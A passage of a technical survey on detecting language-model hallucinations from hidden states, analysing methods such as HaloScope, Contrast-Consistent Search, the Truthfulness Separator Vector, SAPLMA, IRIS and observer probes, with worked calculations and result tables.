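The squared distance from the overall average is therefore π²‖Δ‖² for the faithful centre and (1 − π)²‖Δ‖² for the hallucinated centre. The average lies closer to the centre of the larger class, so hallucinations are further out only when π is below 0.5. At 0.5 the distances are equal, and above 0.5 the faithful outputs are further out.

Single outputs also scatter around their class centre. Suppose that v₁ points along Δ and that the variances along it are s²_true and s²_hal. The average squared position of hallucinations then exceeds that of faithful outputs by

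(s²_hal − s²_true) + (1 − 2π)‖Δ‖²

If the variances are equal, only the second term remains, and its sign depends on π alone. The table shows this for normal distributions with variance 1 and a shift of 2.

| π | Faithful centre | Hallucinated centre | Squared distances | AUROC of squared position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.4 | 1.6 | 0.16 and 2.56 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.50 |
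| 0.7 | −1.4 | 0.6 | 1.96 and 0.36 | 0.32 |

The unsquared position has an AUROC of 0.92 in all three rows. HaloScope cannot use it directly, because singular value decomposition does not determine whether v₁ or −v₁ points towards the hallucinations. Squaring makes the sign irrelevant but requires an assumption about π. A small labelled sample would usually be enough to determine the sign.

The groups are noisy even when the assumption holds. At π = 0.2, a cutoff of 2.25 puts about 240 of 1,000 outputs in the "hallucinated" group, 108 of them hallucinations and 132 faithful. The "truthful" group of 760 contains the other 92 hallucinations. More than half of the "hallucinated" pseudo-labels are wrong, but a classifier can still learn from them because hallucinations make up 45% of the "hallucinated" group and 12% of the "truthful" group. Of the 132 mislabelled faithful outputs, 109 lie on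 the opposite side of the average from the hallucinations. A classifier with a smooth boundary may fit these wrong labels only partly, which could explain why Du and colleagues' classifier beat the raw membership score on all four datasets. At π = 0.7, the same training would teach the classifier to reverse the two labels.

A difference in variance between the two classes can move the turning point. If hallucinations have a variance of 2 and faithful outputs a variance of 1, the average scores become equal at π = 0.625 instead of 0.5. If the variances are swapped, the scores become equal at π = 0.375.

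Values of π near or above 0.5 are common in research datasets. In a pilot reported in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026), a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters hallucinated on 370 of TruthfulQA's 817 questions, so π was 0.45. At that π, with equal variances and a shift of 2, the squared position would have an AUROC of only 0.55. HaloScope's AUROC of 0.786 on TruthfulQA came from a different model, and it may be higher because that model's π was lower, because the spreads were unequal, or because the validation labels helped. Most answers in Agnimo and colleagues' experiments were errors, so the minority assumption would be false there.

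Du and colleagues varied the number of unlabelled outputs and how the model sampled them, but not π. The effect of π would be easy to test on any labelled dataset. One could fix the layer and k in advance, drop faithful or hallucinated outputs at random until π is 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, and measure AUROC on the same test set each time.

### When topic or length dominates the variance

The derivation assumed that v₁ points along Δ, but singular value decomposition finds the direction with the greatest variance, which may be unrelated to truth. The variance along Δ is the variance within each class plus π(1 − π)‖Δ‖². In the example with π = 0.2, this is 1 + 0.16 × 4 = 1.64. If answer length varies along another direction with a variance of 9, v₁ is the length direction. The membership score is then high for unusually short or long answers, whether or not they are true.

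The score weights each direction by its singular value, which limits the benefit of using more directions. With k = 2, the length direction contributes about 93% of the average score in this example and the truth direction 7%. Topic can dominate the score in the same way. In a log that is mostly about football with some questions about chemistry, the chemistry answers lie furthest out. If the model is worse at chemistry, the classifier may have a good AUROC even though it has learned to recognise chemistry rather than hallucinations.

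A low proportion of hallucinations, π, makes this problem worse. The shift adds 0.25‖Δ‖² to the variance at π = 0.5, 0.16‖Δ‖² at 0.2 and less than 0.05‖Δ‖² at 0.05, so the direction is hard to find when hallucinations are rare, although their side is then easy to identify. The direction is easiest to find near π = 0.5, but there the squared position no longer shows which side the hallucinations are on.

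Lee and colleagues measured the size of the shift in three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, using supplied pairs of right and wrong answers instead of the models' own outputs. The shift accounted for less than 3% of the total variance, although the class averages were 1.2 to 1.6 standard deviations apart along it. It also carried nearly all of the signal that distinguished right answers from wrong ones. When Lee and colleagues estimated Δ from labels, position along it alone gave an AUROC of 0.834. Removing this direction reduced the AUROC of a classifier trained on labels from 0.928 to 0.499, which is about chance.

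They then compared two ways of reducing the hidden states before training with labels. Directions with the greatest variance gave 0.795, while directions chosen to separate the classes gave 0.926. In another comparison, with 100 variance directions, the gap was much smaller, at 0.929 against 0.941. This suggests that the truth direction is among the top 100 but not reliably among the first few, which HaloScope uses.

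HaloScope itself had an average AUROC of 0.606 on these answer pairs. It did best on the dialogue part of HaluEval (0.658), although π is 0.5 there and the equal-variance model predicts an AUROC of 0.5. Unequal variances or label-based tuning could explain the difference. Lee and colleagues stress that Du and colleagues did not design the method for supplied pairs. In the pilot with Qwen, the direction learned from supplied pairs had an AUROC of 0.477 on the model's own answers, so the 3% figure may not hold for real outputs either.

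Differences in topic also limit reuse. *Bolster Hallucination Detection via Prompt-Guided Data Augmentation* (2025) criticises HaloScope for relying on unlabelled data from the same distribution as the test data. Du and colleagues tested the directions from TriviaQA on TruthfulQA and got 0.763, close to the original 0.786, but the classifier still learned from TruthfulQA outputs. They acknowledge that a drastic shift between the unlabelled and test data harms the method.

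### Adding a faithful set: positive-unlabelled learning

A set of outputs checked to be faithful can replace the assumption that hallucinations are the minority. Statisticians call this positive-unlabelled learning, because only one class has labels, here the faithful outputs, and the unlabelled outputs include both faithful and hallucinated ones. One-class detectors also learn from outputs labelled faithful, but they ignore the unlabelled outputs.

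The simplest version trains a classifier to distinguish the unlabelled outputs from the checked ones. At any point in the space of hidden states, the ratio of the two densities is

P(x) / P_true(x) = (1 − π) + π × P_hal(x) / P_true(x)

The right side rises with P_hal(x)/P_true(x) for every π above 0. With enough data, a classifier trained to separate unlabelled from checked outputs therefore ranks outputs in the same order as one trained to separate hallucinated from faithful outputs, whether π is above or below 0.5. A low π still weakens the signal, so training takes many examples. If the classifier's score has an AUROC of 0.9 for hallucinated against faithful outputs and π is 0.2, its AUROC for unlabelled against checked outputs is only 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58.

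Setting a threshold requires knowing π, the fraction of unlabelled outputs that are hallucinated. Suppose a threshold flags 30% of the unlabelled outputs and 10% of the outputs that were checked and found correct. If π is 0.25, the threshold catches (0.30 − 0.75 × 0.10)/0.25 = 90% of hallucinations. If π is 0.4, it catches only (0.30 − 0.60 × 0.10)/0.4 = 60%.

The calculation also assumes that the checked outputs are a representative sample of all faithful ones. If people mainly checked short answers about well-known subjects, the classifier will treat long answers and obscure subjects as signs of hallucination.

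### Contrast-Consistent Search

Collin Burns and colleagues introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) in 2022 as a way to find what a model represents as true without labels. The method writes each question out twice, for example "Is 17 a prime number? Yes" and "Is 17 a prime number? No". Exactly one of the two texts is true. A probe assigns a probability to each, p₊ for the first and p₋ for the second, and training minimises

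(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

averaged over all pairs. The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second rules out the answer "0.5 for everything". Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25.

Truth satisfies these conditions, but so does any other property that exactly one text in each pair has. The most obvious is ending in "Yes", which the method removes by subtracting the average hidden state of all "Yes" texts from the hidden state of each one, and doing the same for the "No" texts. This does not remove properties that the "Yes" text has in some pairs and the "No" text has in others. Agreement with popular belief is one such property. For example, many people believe that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis, so that claim agrees with popular belief and its negation does not. A probe for popular belief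 therefore has as low a loss as a probe for truth, though the two would often give opposite answers on TruthfulQA.

With 500 pairs and hidden states of 4,096 coordinates, the 1,000 vectors are usually linearly independent. For almost any way of picking one text from each pair, some linear probe then gives every picked text a probability near 1 and every other text a probability near 0. There are 2⁵⁰⁰ ways of picking, and nearly all of them can have a loss close to 0. Which one training finds depends on the starting point and on which properties stand out most in the hidden states. Swapping all the answers of a perfectly consistent probe also leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss can't determine whether a high probability means "true" or "false".

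Du and colleagues compared CCS trained on human-written answers with CCS trained on the model's own outputs. Training on the model's outputs worked better in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. This version beat perplexity on TruthfulQA and TyDiQA-GP with both models but trailed it by 0.09 to 0.18 AUROC on TriviaQA and CoQA. Its AUROC on CoQA with LLaMA-2 was 0.513, barely above chance, as one would expect if the probe had found some consistent property other than truth.

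### The Truthfulness Separator Vector

In *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection*, Park, Du and colleagues (2025) change the hidden states before using them to detect hallucinations, whereas HaloScope and CCS use them unchanged. Their Truthfulness Separator Vector (TSV) is a single vector v with the same dimension as a hidden state. After the model finishes an answer, they feed the question and answer back in and add 5v to the hidden state of every token at one layer. The later layers process the altered states as usual. The model's parameters stay fixed, and removing the vector restores normal behaviour.

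Training adjusts v so that faithful and hallucinated answers end up in different places at the last layer. The method rescales the final hidden state r of the last token to length 1 and compares it with two prototypes, μ_true and μ_hal, which are running averages for the two classes. The probability that the answer is truthful is

exp(10 μ_true·r) / (exp(10 μ_true·r) + exp(10 μ_hal·r))

If the inner products are 0.6 and 0.4, this is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88.

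The first stage trains v and the prototypes on labelled answers alone, 32 for TruthfulQA and 64 for each of the other datasets. The second stage adds unlabelled outputs. Giving each output its more probable class could put far too many in one class, so Park and colleagues assign pseudo-labels by optimal transport. This method chooses the labels jointly, matching the current detector's probabilities as closely as possible while keeping the class shares the same as among the labelled examples.

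Suppose the detector gives four outputs hallucination probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and half of the labelled examples are hallucinations. Ordinary classification would label all four outputs as hallucinations. Optimal transport labels the first two as hallucinations and the other two as truthful, to match that proportion. In practice the assignments are probabilities, although nearly all are close to 0 or 1. The method then keeps the 128 outputs on which the pseudo-label and the detector agree most confidently, adds them to the labelled set, and trains for another 20 rounds.

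The table gives AUROC with Llama 3.1 8B. SAPLMA is a probe trained on fully labelled data.

| Method | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | SciQ | NQ Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.714 | 0.763 | 0.526 | 0.503 |
| HaloScope | 0.706 | 0.762 | 0.761 | 0.627 |
| SAPLMA, all labels | 0.782 | 0.837 | 0.773 | 0.628 |
| TSV, 32 or 64 labels only | 0.809 | 0.808 | 0.820 | 0.712 |
| TSV, with unlabelled outputs added | 0.842 | 0.840 | 0.858 | 0.761 |
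| TSV, all labels | 0.855 | 0.872 | 0.886 | 0.780 |

The unlabelled outputs add between 0.03 and 0.05, so most of the performance comes from the labelled examples and the learned vector. The label budget is also larger than 32, because Park and colleagues used 100 further labelled questions to choose the layer for each dataset. This brings the total to 132 labels for TruthfulQA and 164 for the others. Compared with full labelling, the reduction in labels is large for TriviaQA, which has more than 7,000 training answers, but modest for TruthfulQA, which has only about 500.

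### What the ablations leave open

Without the steering vector v, the same procedure scored 0.522 on TruthfulQA, which Park and colleagues take as evidence that reshaping the hidden states is essential. However, that version only averages the unaltered last-layer states of each class and compares new answers with the averages. SAPLMA's score of 0.782 shows that the unaltered states contain much more information than this comparison uses. LoRA, a standard method for fine-tuning a model with a small number of extra parameters, reached 0.836 on TruthfulQA and 0.820 on TriviaQA under the same training scheme. Using a steering vector may therefore matter less than adapting the model in some way, although the vector has about 4,000 trainable parameters and LoRA has 3.4 million.

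A strongly regularised probe trained on the same 132 or 164 labels would be a more informative baseline. Lee and colleagues found that a probe restricted to three class-separating directions beat one that used all coordinates with up to 200 labels, but did worse from 500 labels on. Their result again concerns supplied answer pairs.

Unlabelled outputs help less when more of their pseudo-labels are wrong. Of the 128 selected outputs, 95% had the right pseudo-label on TruthfulQA and 89% on TriviaQA. When Park and colleagues flipped TruthfulQA pseudo-labels until 25% were wrong, AUROC fell from 0.842 to 0.813, close to the 0.809 without unlabelled outputs. Selecting only the most confident outputs did not help. In the smallest selection on TriviaQA, every pseudo-label was right, but AUROC was 0.783, below the 0.808 from labels alone. The most confident cases may be so similar to each other that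 they pull the prototypes away from harder ones.

TSV does not reverse at π = 0.5, because the labelled examples determine which prototype is which. It still needs an estimate of π for the capacities, and 32 labels give a rough one. If 14 of the 32 are hallucinations, the true share could plausibly be between 0.28 and 0.61. A wrong estimate seems to do little harm. On TruthfulQA, assuming equal shares gave 0.832, and using the true shares gave 0.843.

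Park and colleagues also drew labelled sets whose class shares were the reverse of those in the unlabelled data, which lowered AUROC from 0.842 to 0.821 on TruthfulQA and from 0.858 to 0.827 on SciQ. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to varying π, but it changes the labelled set and not the mixture. The size of the shift also depends on how imbalanced the data are. If 45% of the unlabelled outputs are hallucinations, reversing the shares raises the assumed share only to 55%.

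A vector learned on TruthfulQA had an AUROC of 0.798 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.840 for one learned on TriviaQA itself. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, TSV scored 0.766 on TruthfulQA and 0.750 on SciQ, well below the 0.842 and 0.858 it scored with the small model. It still beat HaloScope, which scored 0.674 and 0.603. With the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, TSV did worse on TruthfulQA than with the 7-billion version, but better on SciQ.

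The rule for labelling test answers affects scores as much as the choice of model does. When GPT-4o replaced the BLEURT similarity rule for labelling the small Llama model's answers, TSV's score fell from 0.842 to 0.751 on TruthfulQA, and CCS's score fell from 0.771 to 0.527 on SciQ. TSV still scored highest of the five methods compared.

### Other ways to stretch a few labels

Newer methods use a small labelled set in ways that avoid estimating π. Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLaG*, start from the idea that hallucinations have several causes, so a single direction or pair of prototypes cannot capture them all. Their detector combines hidden states with seven simple statistics, including the mean and minimum log probability, the mean token entropy and the answer length. It assigns each answer partly to each of K groups, and every group has its own linear score s_g. With r_g as the degree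 of membership in group g, the overall score is

s = log Σ_g r_g exp(s_g)

where a higher value means more truthful. The groups have no labels and emerge during training.

The detector first learns from labelled pairs to score the truthful answer above the hallucinated one. It then selects the unlabelled outputs that belong most clearly to each group, and trains the group's score to keep the highest scorers among them above the lowest. This requires neither pseudo-labels nor the proportion of hallucinated outputs, since even a group made up almost entirely of hallucinations has higher and lower scorers. But the detector is training on the order it already produces, so if the labelled examples taught it the wrong order for a group, the unlabelled outputs will reinforce that error. Ye and colleagues report better results than earlier detectors with both full and limited labels.

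*Cross Paraphrastic Invariance Learning for Hallucination Detection* (2026) gets more training pairs from each label when answers are based on a supplied document. It translates labelled texts into another language and back to create paraphrases that should keep the same label. It then trains a network to place paraphrases close together and to separate texts that share a document but have opposite labels. The network cannot separate these texts by topic, which addresses the weakness of directions chosen by variance. The paper reports that, with 1% of the labels, the method beat baselines that used all of them.

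*A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations* (2026) also holds the topic fixed, by working on one prompt at a time. The model answers the prompt many times, a person checks a few answers, and the method spreads those labels to the rest according to their positions in an embedding space. Average accuracy ranged from 83% to 93% across six models of 7 to 11 billion parameters. However, the classes were unbalanced. For Mistral, an accuracy of 87% and an F1 score of 0.92 imply that always guessing the more common class would have been right at least about 77% of the time. The method also needs new checked answers for every prompt, so it suits a developer building a labelled dataset better than one who has to score each new question as it arrives.

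## Probes trained on automatic labels

HaloScope and the Truthfulness Separator Vector look for structure in unlabelled hidden states. A more direct approach is to label every output with a program or a language model, then train an ordinary probe on those labels. Slow labelling is acceptable because it happens only once, and the trained probe needs neither the labeller nor a reference answer. The probe can be more accurate than the labeller or copy its mistakes, depending on what kind of mistakes they are.

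### SAPLMA, a probe with true labels

*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) introduced SAPLMA, the probe that many later methods build on. SAPLMA runs a statement through the language model and takes the last token's hidden state at one layer, a vector of 4,096 numbers. A small network with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units turns this vector into a probability p that the statement is true, so 1 − p can be used as the detector score.

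Azaria and Mitchell trained and tested their probe on 6,084 true and false statements covering six topics. For five topics, they filled templates from tables. "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" is true, and taking the number from another row gives the false "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". ChatGPT wrote the statements for the sixth topic, scientific facts, and two people checked them. The probe was trained on five topics and tested on the remaining one, so its accuracy didn't depend on training examples from the test topic. At the best layer, average accuracy was 71% for OPT with 6.7 billion parameters and 83% for Llama 2 with 7 billion. When OPT was prompted with a few labelled examples and asked to label the statements itself, its accuracy was only about 54%.

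### From prepared statements to a model's own answers

Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, reproduced these results and then made the test harder. Random substitution produces many absurd statements, such as one about zebras flying, so they chose false statements to which the model assigned about the same probability as the true ones. A Llama 2 probe trained on the original statements was 83% accurate on those and 74% accurate on the new ones. Its accuracy on statements about animals fell from 79% to 58%. Some information about truth evidently remains when the model's probabilities don't separate true statements from false ones.

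In the second step, Llama 2 and OPT generated the text by answering each TriviaQA question ten times, and GPT-4o mini labelled the answers. Probes trained and tested on these answers had an average accuracy of only 55% to 59%, depending on the model and layer. Adjusting the threshold did not help.

This test is harder than ordinary use because Servedio and colleagues kept only questions that a model answered correctly about half the time, so a probe gained nothing by recognising questions that the model always gets wrong. Results were better on an earlier, easier test, in which Azaria and Mitchell had OPT continue true statements and human judges checked 245 of the resulting sentences. In the reproduction, the last-layer probe had an AUROC of 0.77 on these sentences. Its accuracy was 64% with a threshold of 0.5 on the probability of truth and 73% with a threshold of about 0.89. The probe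 ranked the sentences fairly well but gave too many high probabilities.

### Labels from names and from semantic entropy

MIND, a method from 2024, builds its training data from Wikipedia. It cuts off an article, has the model write the next sentence, and compares the names in that sentence with those in the original. If they don't match, the sentence counts as a hallucination. This requires no human annotation, but a true sentence gets the wrong label whenever it mentions something missing from the original sentence, even if the article mentions it elsewhere. *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes* (Srey, Wu and Luu, 2025) gives the example of a model that continues a text on Marie Curie by correctly calling her the first woman to win the Davy Medal, which MIND labels a hallucination.

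In tests by Srey and colleagues, a MIND probe agreed with about 70% of MIND's own labels on held-out data. On three datasets with other labels, its average accuracy was between 51% and 54%. That comparison put MIND at a disadvantage, because the hidden states came from a Llama 3.1 model reading other models' text, while MIND is meant to use the hidden states of the model that wrote the text. Srey and colleagues report accuracy, not AUROC, so a badly placed threshold may also explain part of the low accuracy.

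Semantic entropy probes are trained on a different automatic label, the semantic entropy of a model's repeated answers to the same question. They therefore predict the model's uncertainty rather than whether an answer is true, and they are trained to give low scores to misconceptions that the model always repeats.

*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) cites an AUROC of 0.809 for semantic entropy probes and 0.803 for SAPLMA on LLaMA answers in RAGTruth. The semantic entropy probes, which predict uncertainty, performed about as well as SAPLMA, at least on this task.

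### IRIS and labels from stated confidence

Srey and colleagues propose IRIS, which uses the model's stated confidence as pseudo-labels. Llama 3.1 8B reasons step by step about whether a statement is true and gives a probability that it is correct. A network the same size as SAPLMA's then learns to predict this probability from the last hidden state of the reasoning. The model still has to write out its reasoning for every statement at test time, so IRIS takes more compute than a probe that needs only one pass over a finished answer.

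The table gives average accuracy in per cent. True-False is mostly Azaria and Mitchell's dataset, HaluEval2 contains ChatGPT responses, and HELM contains six models' continuations of Wikipedia articles.

| Method | Training labels | True-False | HaluEval2 | HELM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIND | matching names | 52.4 | 50.7 | 54.1 |
| Step-by-step verdict, no probe | none | 87.5 | 60.8 | 62.1 |
| IRIS | stated confidence | 90.4 | 70.6 | 68.4 |
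| SAPLMA | true labels | 89.7 | 73.3 | 73.6 |
| IRIS hidden states | true labels | 91.3 | 76.7 | 77.8 |

Training on automatic labels instead of true ones lowers accuracy by about one percentage point on the prepared statements, but by six to nine points on text written by models. The HaluEval2 average should also be treated with caution, because IRIS and both probes trained on true labels have the same accuracy, 93.22%, on its open-domain part, as one would expect if each gave every response the same verdict.

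IRIS transferred fairly well between datasets. When Srey and colleagues trained it on one of six subsets and tested it on another, accuracy fell by 3.1 points on average. The largest drops were about ten points. For example, accuracy on continuations by the model Falcon fell from 68% to 57% when IRIS was trained on statements about cities.

### A loss function for doubtful labels

IRIS uses two techniques that are meant to limit the damage from wrong pseudo-labels. Let ỹ be the pseudo-label and ŷ the probe's current prediction, both probabilities that the statement is true. Soft bootstrapping replaces the pseudo-label with a mixture of the two:

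t = βỹ + (1 − β)ŷ

Symmetric cross-entropy then adds a second term to the usual loss, with the prediction and the target swapped:

L = −[t log ŷ + (1 − t) log(1 − ŷ)] − φ[ŷ log t + (1 − ŷ) log(1 − t)]

Suppose a false statement has a pseudo-label of 0.9, but the probe gives it a probability of 0.2. With β = 0.8, the target is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. The first term of the loss is 1.28 and the second, with φ = 1, is 1.20, so the total is 2.47. Ordinary cross-entropy with the original pseudo-label would give 1.47.

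The damage a wrong label does depends on how strongly the loss pushes the probe's raw output (the number that a sigmoid function turns into ŷ), so the higher loss does not mean that the wrong label does more damage. If training treats the target as fixed, the first term pushes with strength t − ŷ and the second with strength φŷ(1 − ŷ) log(t/(1 − t)). The table shows the push towards the wrong label of 0.9 for three predictions.

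| Current prediction ŷ | Ordinary cross-entropy | IRIS loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.72 |

With ordinary cross-entropy, a wrong label has more influence on training when the probe assigns it a lower probability. With the IRIS loss, this influence stays almost constant, so labels that the probe considers very unlikely no longer dominate training. The same applies to correct labels that the probe wrongly considers unlikely, so the method works only if the probe is usually right when it is confident.

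Nearly all of this effect comes from the second term. With a fixed target, t − ŷ equals β(ỹ − ŷ), so bootstrapping weakens the first push by the same factor for right and wrong labels. Srey and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, which largely cancels such a uniform change. If training also differentiates through the ŷ inside the target, bootstrapping rewards confident predictions as well.

Srey and colleagues varied β and φ on HELM and report that bootstrapping and the second term both improved accuracy, while values of φ above 1 lowered it considerably. Replacing the whole loss with absolute or squared error, while keeping the bootstrapping, gave accuracies of only 62.5% and 58.2%. This suggests that cross-entropy works better than those losses, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the swapped term. Choosing β and φ by accuracy also requires true labels, which IRIS is supposed to avoid.

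### When a probe can outdo its labeller

Let p(x) be the probability that an output with hidden state x is a hallucination. Suppose the labeller flags a share a of hallucinations and a smaller share b of faithful outputs, and makes its errors at random. The chance that an output gets the label "hallucination" is then

b + (a − b)p(x)

With a = 0.7 and b = 0.2, this probability is 0.25 for an output with p(x) = 0.1 and 0.65 for one with p(x) = 0.9. It ranks outputs in the same order as p(x), so a probe with enough training data would learn the correct ranking even though some of the labels are wrong. The labeller's yes-or-no labels have an AUROC of only 0.75. The probe can do better if the hidden states separate hallucinations from correct outputs well, because it averages the labeller's errors over many similar outputs.

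Labelling errors that depend on the input do not average out. Suppose a labeller that compares names flags 80% of faithful sentences and 90% of hallucinated ones when they contain a new name. A sentence with a new name and p(x) = 0.1 then has an 81% chance of being labelled "hallucination". A probe that can recognise new names in the hidden state will learn to rank this sentence above the output with p(x) = 0.9 in the first example, and more training data will make it reproduce this error more closely. But if the hidden state contains no information about what misleads the labeller, the errors act like random ones.

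Srey and colleagues trained a probe, IRIS, on labels from SAR, an uncertainty score that gives little weight to tokens that hardly affect the meaning. SAR alone, split at its median, classified 59.9% of True-False statements correctly, while IRIS classified 73.9% correctly. On HELM, accuracy rose from 58.7% to 66.1%. Part of the gain may come from the probe's input, which is hidden states from step-by-step reasoning that SAR does not use.

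To mislead the model, they also added "I think the answer is false" to the prompts. Adding it only to the reasoning prompt lowered the probe's accuracy on True-False slightly, from 90.4% to 88.9%. Adding it to the prompt that asks for a probability reduced the stated confidence to zero for all statements, which made the labels useless for training.

### A judge's labels for 15,000 SQuAD answers

In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) had Llama 2 7B answer questions about passages from SQuAD v2, including some questions that the passages cannot answer. Two automatic procedures then labelled each answer.

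The first procedure labels a response faithful if it contains a reference answer word for word, even if it also contains invented details. Otherwise, a small embedding model compares the response with the reference answers, and the response counts as faithful if the cosine similarity is at least 0.72. For unanswerable questions, only a refusal such as "not enough information" counts as faithful. In the second procedure, the language model Mistral 7B judges whether the passage fully supports the response.

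The dataset stores both labels, but Salehmohamed and colleagues trained the probes only on the judge's verdict. They used the other label to study cases where the two disagreed, which often involved answers that were close to the reference but went slightly beyond the passage. The experiments therefore don't show whether combining string matching, similarity and a judge produces better training labels than the judge alone.

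The training set had about 10,500 answers and the test set had 5,000. For each answer, the data included the hidden states of all 32 layers for up to 96 tokens. A probe that averaged these into a single vector had a test AUROC of 0.744, and one that processed each layer separately had 0.807. Three small transformers, which can relate tokens and layers to one another, had 0.829 to 0.858. Each probe ran in less than 7 milliseconds, while generating an answer took 4.3 seconds.

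The test labels also come from the Mistral judge, and nobody checked a sample by hand. The AUROC of 0.858 therefore measures how well the probe predicts the judge's labels, including any systematic mistakes. The probes may also score higher by detecting refusals, which count as faithful and have distinctive wording, or answer length, which is detectable because the method fills unused token positions with zeros. Testing the probes only on non-refusal answers of similar length would show how well they perform without these shortcuts. Salehmohamed and colleagues tested only this one model and dataset, so how well the probes transfer is unknown.

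### A mean shift that a linear classifier can read

SAPLMA uses a network with three hidden layers, and the probes for SQuAD answers are even more complex. Lee and colleagues found that this complexity adds almost nothing on prepared pairs of right and wrong answers. Logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the coordinates, had an average AUROC of 0.952 with strong regularisation (a penalty on large weights), compared with 0.919 for SAPLMA's network. When they trained another small network on the same layer as the logistic regression, the two differed by at most 0.002.

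The proposed explanation is that hallucinated answers have nearly the same distribution of hidden states as correct ones, shifted along one direction. Removing this direction reduced detection to chance, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because the removal makes the average hidden states of the two classes equal. That leaves a linear classifier almost nothing to use, even if the classes differ in other ways. The similar performance of linear and non-linear probes is better evidence, since a non-linear probe could have used such differences.

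A classifier using only position along the mean shift did clearly worse than the full logistic regression (0.834), so other directions still help. A direction can help even if it doesn't separate the classes by itself. Suppose that one coordinate contains the truth signal plus an effect of topic, and another contains only the effect of topic. Subtracting the second from the first removes the topic effect. To find the best combination, a classifier has to estimate how thousands of coordinates vary together, which is why regularisation matters so much.

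*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports the same pattern in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per weight. At the best layer, linear probes had an AUROC of 0.904 to 1.000 on four datasets of prepared texts, and neural network probes raised it by at most 0.01. Each dataset had only 400 items, 80 of them for testing, and picking the best layer somewhat inflates the scores.

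One result suggests that surface features help detect hallucinations in some prepared texts. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, a simple measure of how widely the model's first layer spreads its attention had an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.94. Aiersilan attributes this to attention concentrating on the relevant words when the supplied text supports the answer. But a first layer does very little processing, so the score may instead reflect surface differences between right and wrong answers.

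The direction of the shift also depends on the data. The directions from the three datasets that Lee and colleagues used were almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.12. In their pilot, the direction from prepared pairs failed on a Qwen model's own answers, and its cosine similarity to the direction computed from those answers was −0.095. A model's own answers may still contain a linear signal, but the pilot shows that a developer has to learn it from such answers, which makes automatic labels for them more valuable.

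It is less clear whether simple probes are also enough there. On the SQuAD answers, the transformers beat the simplest probe by about 0.1, but that probe averaged over all layers, tokens and padding. Salehmohamed and colleagues did not test a well-regularised linear probe on a single good layer.

### Probes that read another model's text

A probe normally uses the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer, so it can't be applied to models that are available only as a paid service. Rathmayr and colleagues instead give the source text, the question and the finished answer to a second model, the observer. They average the observer's hidden states at a middle layer over the answer's tokens, reduce the result to 512 dimensions, and apply logistic regression.

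Their main probes use human labels for 15,090 RAGTruth responses. On 2,700 test responses by six models, AUROC ranged from 0.879 with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen observer to 0.894 with a 14-billion-parameter one. When they asked the observers directly whether part of an answer lacked support, AUROC was between 0.418 and 0.728, although a better prompt might have raised this.

The pooled AUROC of 0.894 overstates how well the probe detects hallucinations among answers by the same model. GPT-4 hallucinated in 9% of its test responses and Mistral 7B in 56%, so recognising a model's style can raise the pooled score. Within single models, AUROC averaged 0.857, and for GPT-4 it was 0.811.

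Rathmayr and colleagues also trained probes on automatic labels. These came from up to 428,619 answers to questions without a source text, scored by how many words they shared with the reference answer. On RAGTruth, these probes had an AUROC of 0.642 to 0.723. They differed from the probes trained on human labels in layer, precision and number of directions as well as label quality, and their labels measured whether an answer was correct, not whether a source supported it. Probes that were trained on 15,090 human labels and also used all directions had an AUROC of 0.786 to 0.851.

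The probes transferred well to new models. Leaving one of the six models out of the training data lowered AUROC by at most about 0.02, though all six date from 2023. Transfer to HaluEval was uneven, with AUROC of 0.84 to 0.94 for question answering, 0.68 to 0.80 for dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 for summaries. A probe works only with the observer that supplied its training data.

A probe can easily memorise its labels. In the experiments, the probe for the 14-billion-parameter observer, trained on all directions with weak regularisation, had an AUROC of 0.9995 on its training data but only 0.801 on the test data. Either using fewer directions or regularising more strongly closed most of the gap. Overfitting matters even more with automatic labels, because some of them are wrong and the probe memorises those too.

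### Predicting a hallucination before the answer

In *HALP*, Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026) trained probes for vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. The probes use the model's hidden states after it has processed the picture and question but before it generates any text. The system could decline questions with high scores or pass them to a stronger model.

Eight models with 2 to 12 billion parameters all answered the same questions about 10,000 pictures from six benchmarks. GPT-4 compared each answer with the reference and flagged it only if it invented objects, contradicted the reference or was completely wrong. On a sample of 200 answers, GPT-4's judgments matched the consensus of three human annotators 97% of the time.

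The judge could agree with people this often and still mislabel many hallucinations, because only about one answer in ten was a hallucination. If the sample had the same proportion, it contained about 20 hallucinations, and the six disagreements could affect up to 30% of them. A judge that never flagged anything would then have agreed with people about 90% of the time.

At the last layer, probes on the final token of the question had an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.93 for seven models and 0.61 for FastVLM. Probes that used only the picture averaged 0.69. Rathmayr and colleagues used observer probes, which read the hidden states of a model other than the one writing the response. On the last token before the response, AUROC was only about 0.52, because the observer's hidden states at that point contain no information about what the other model will write.

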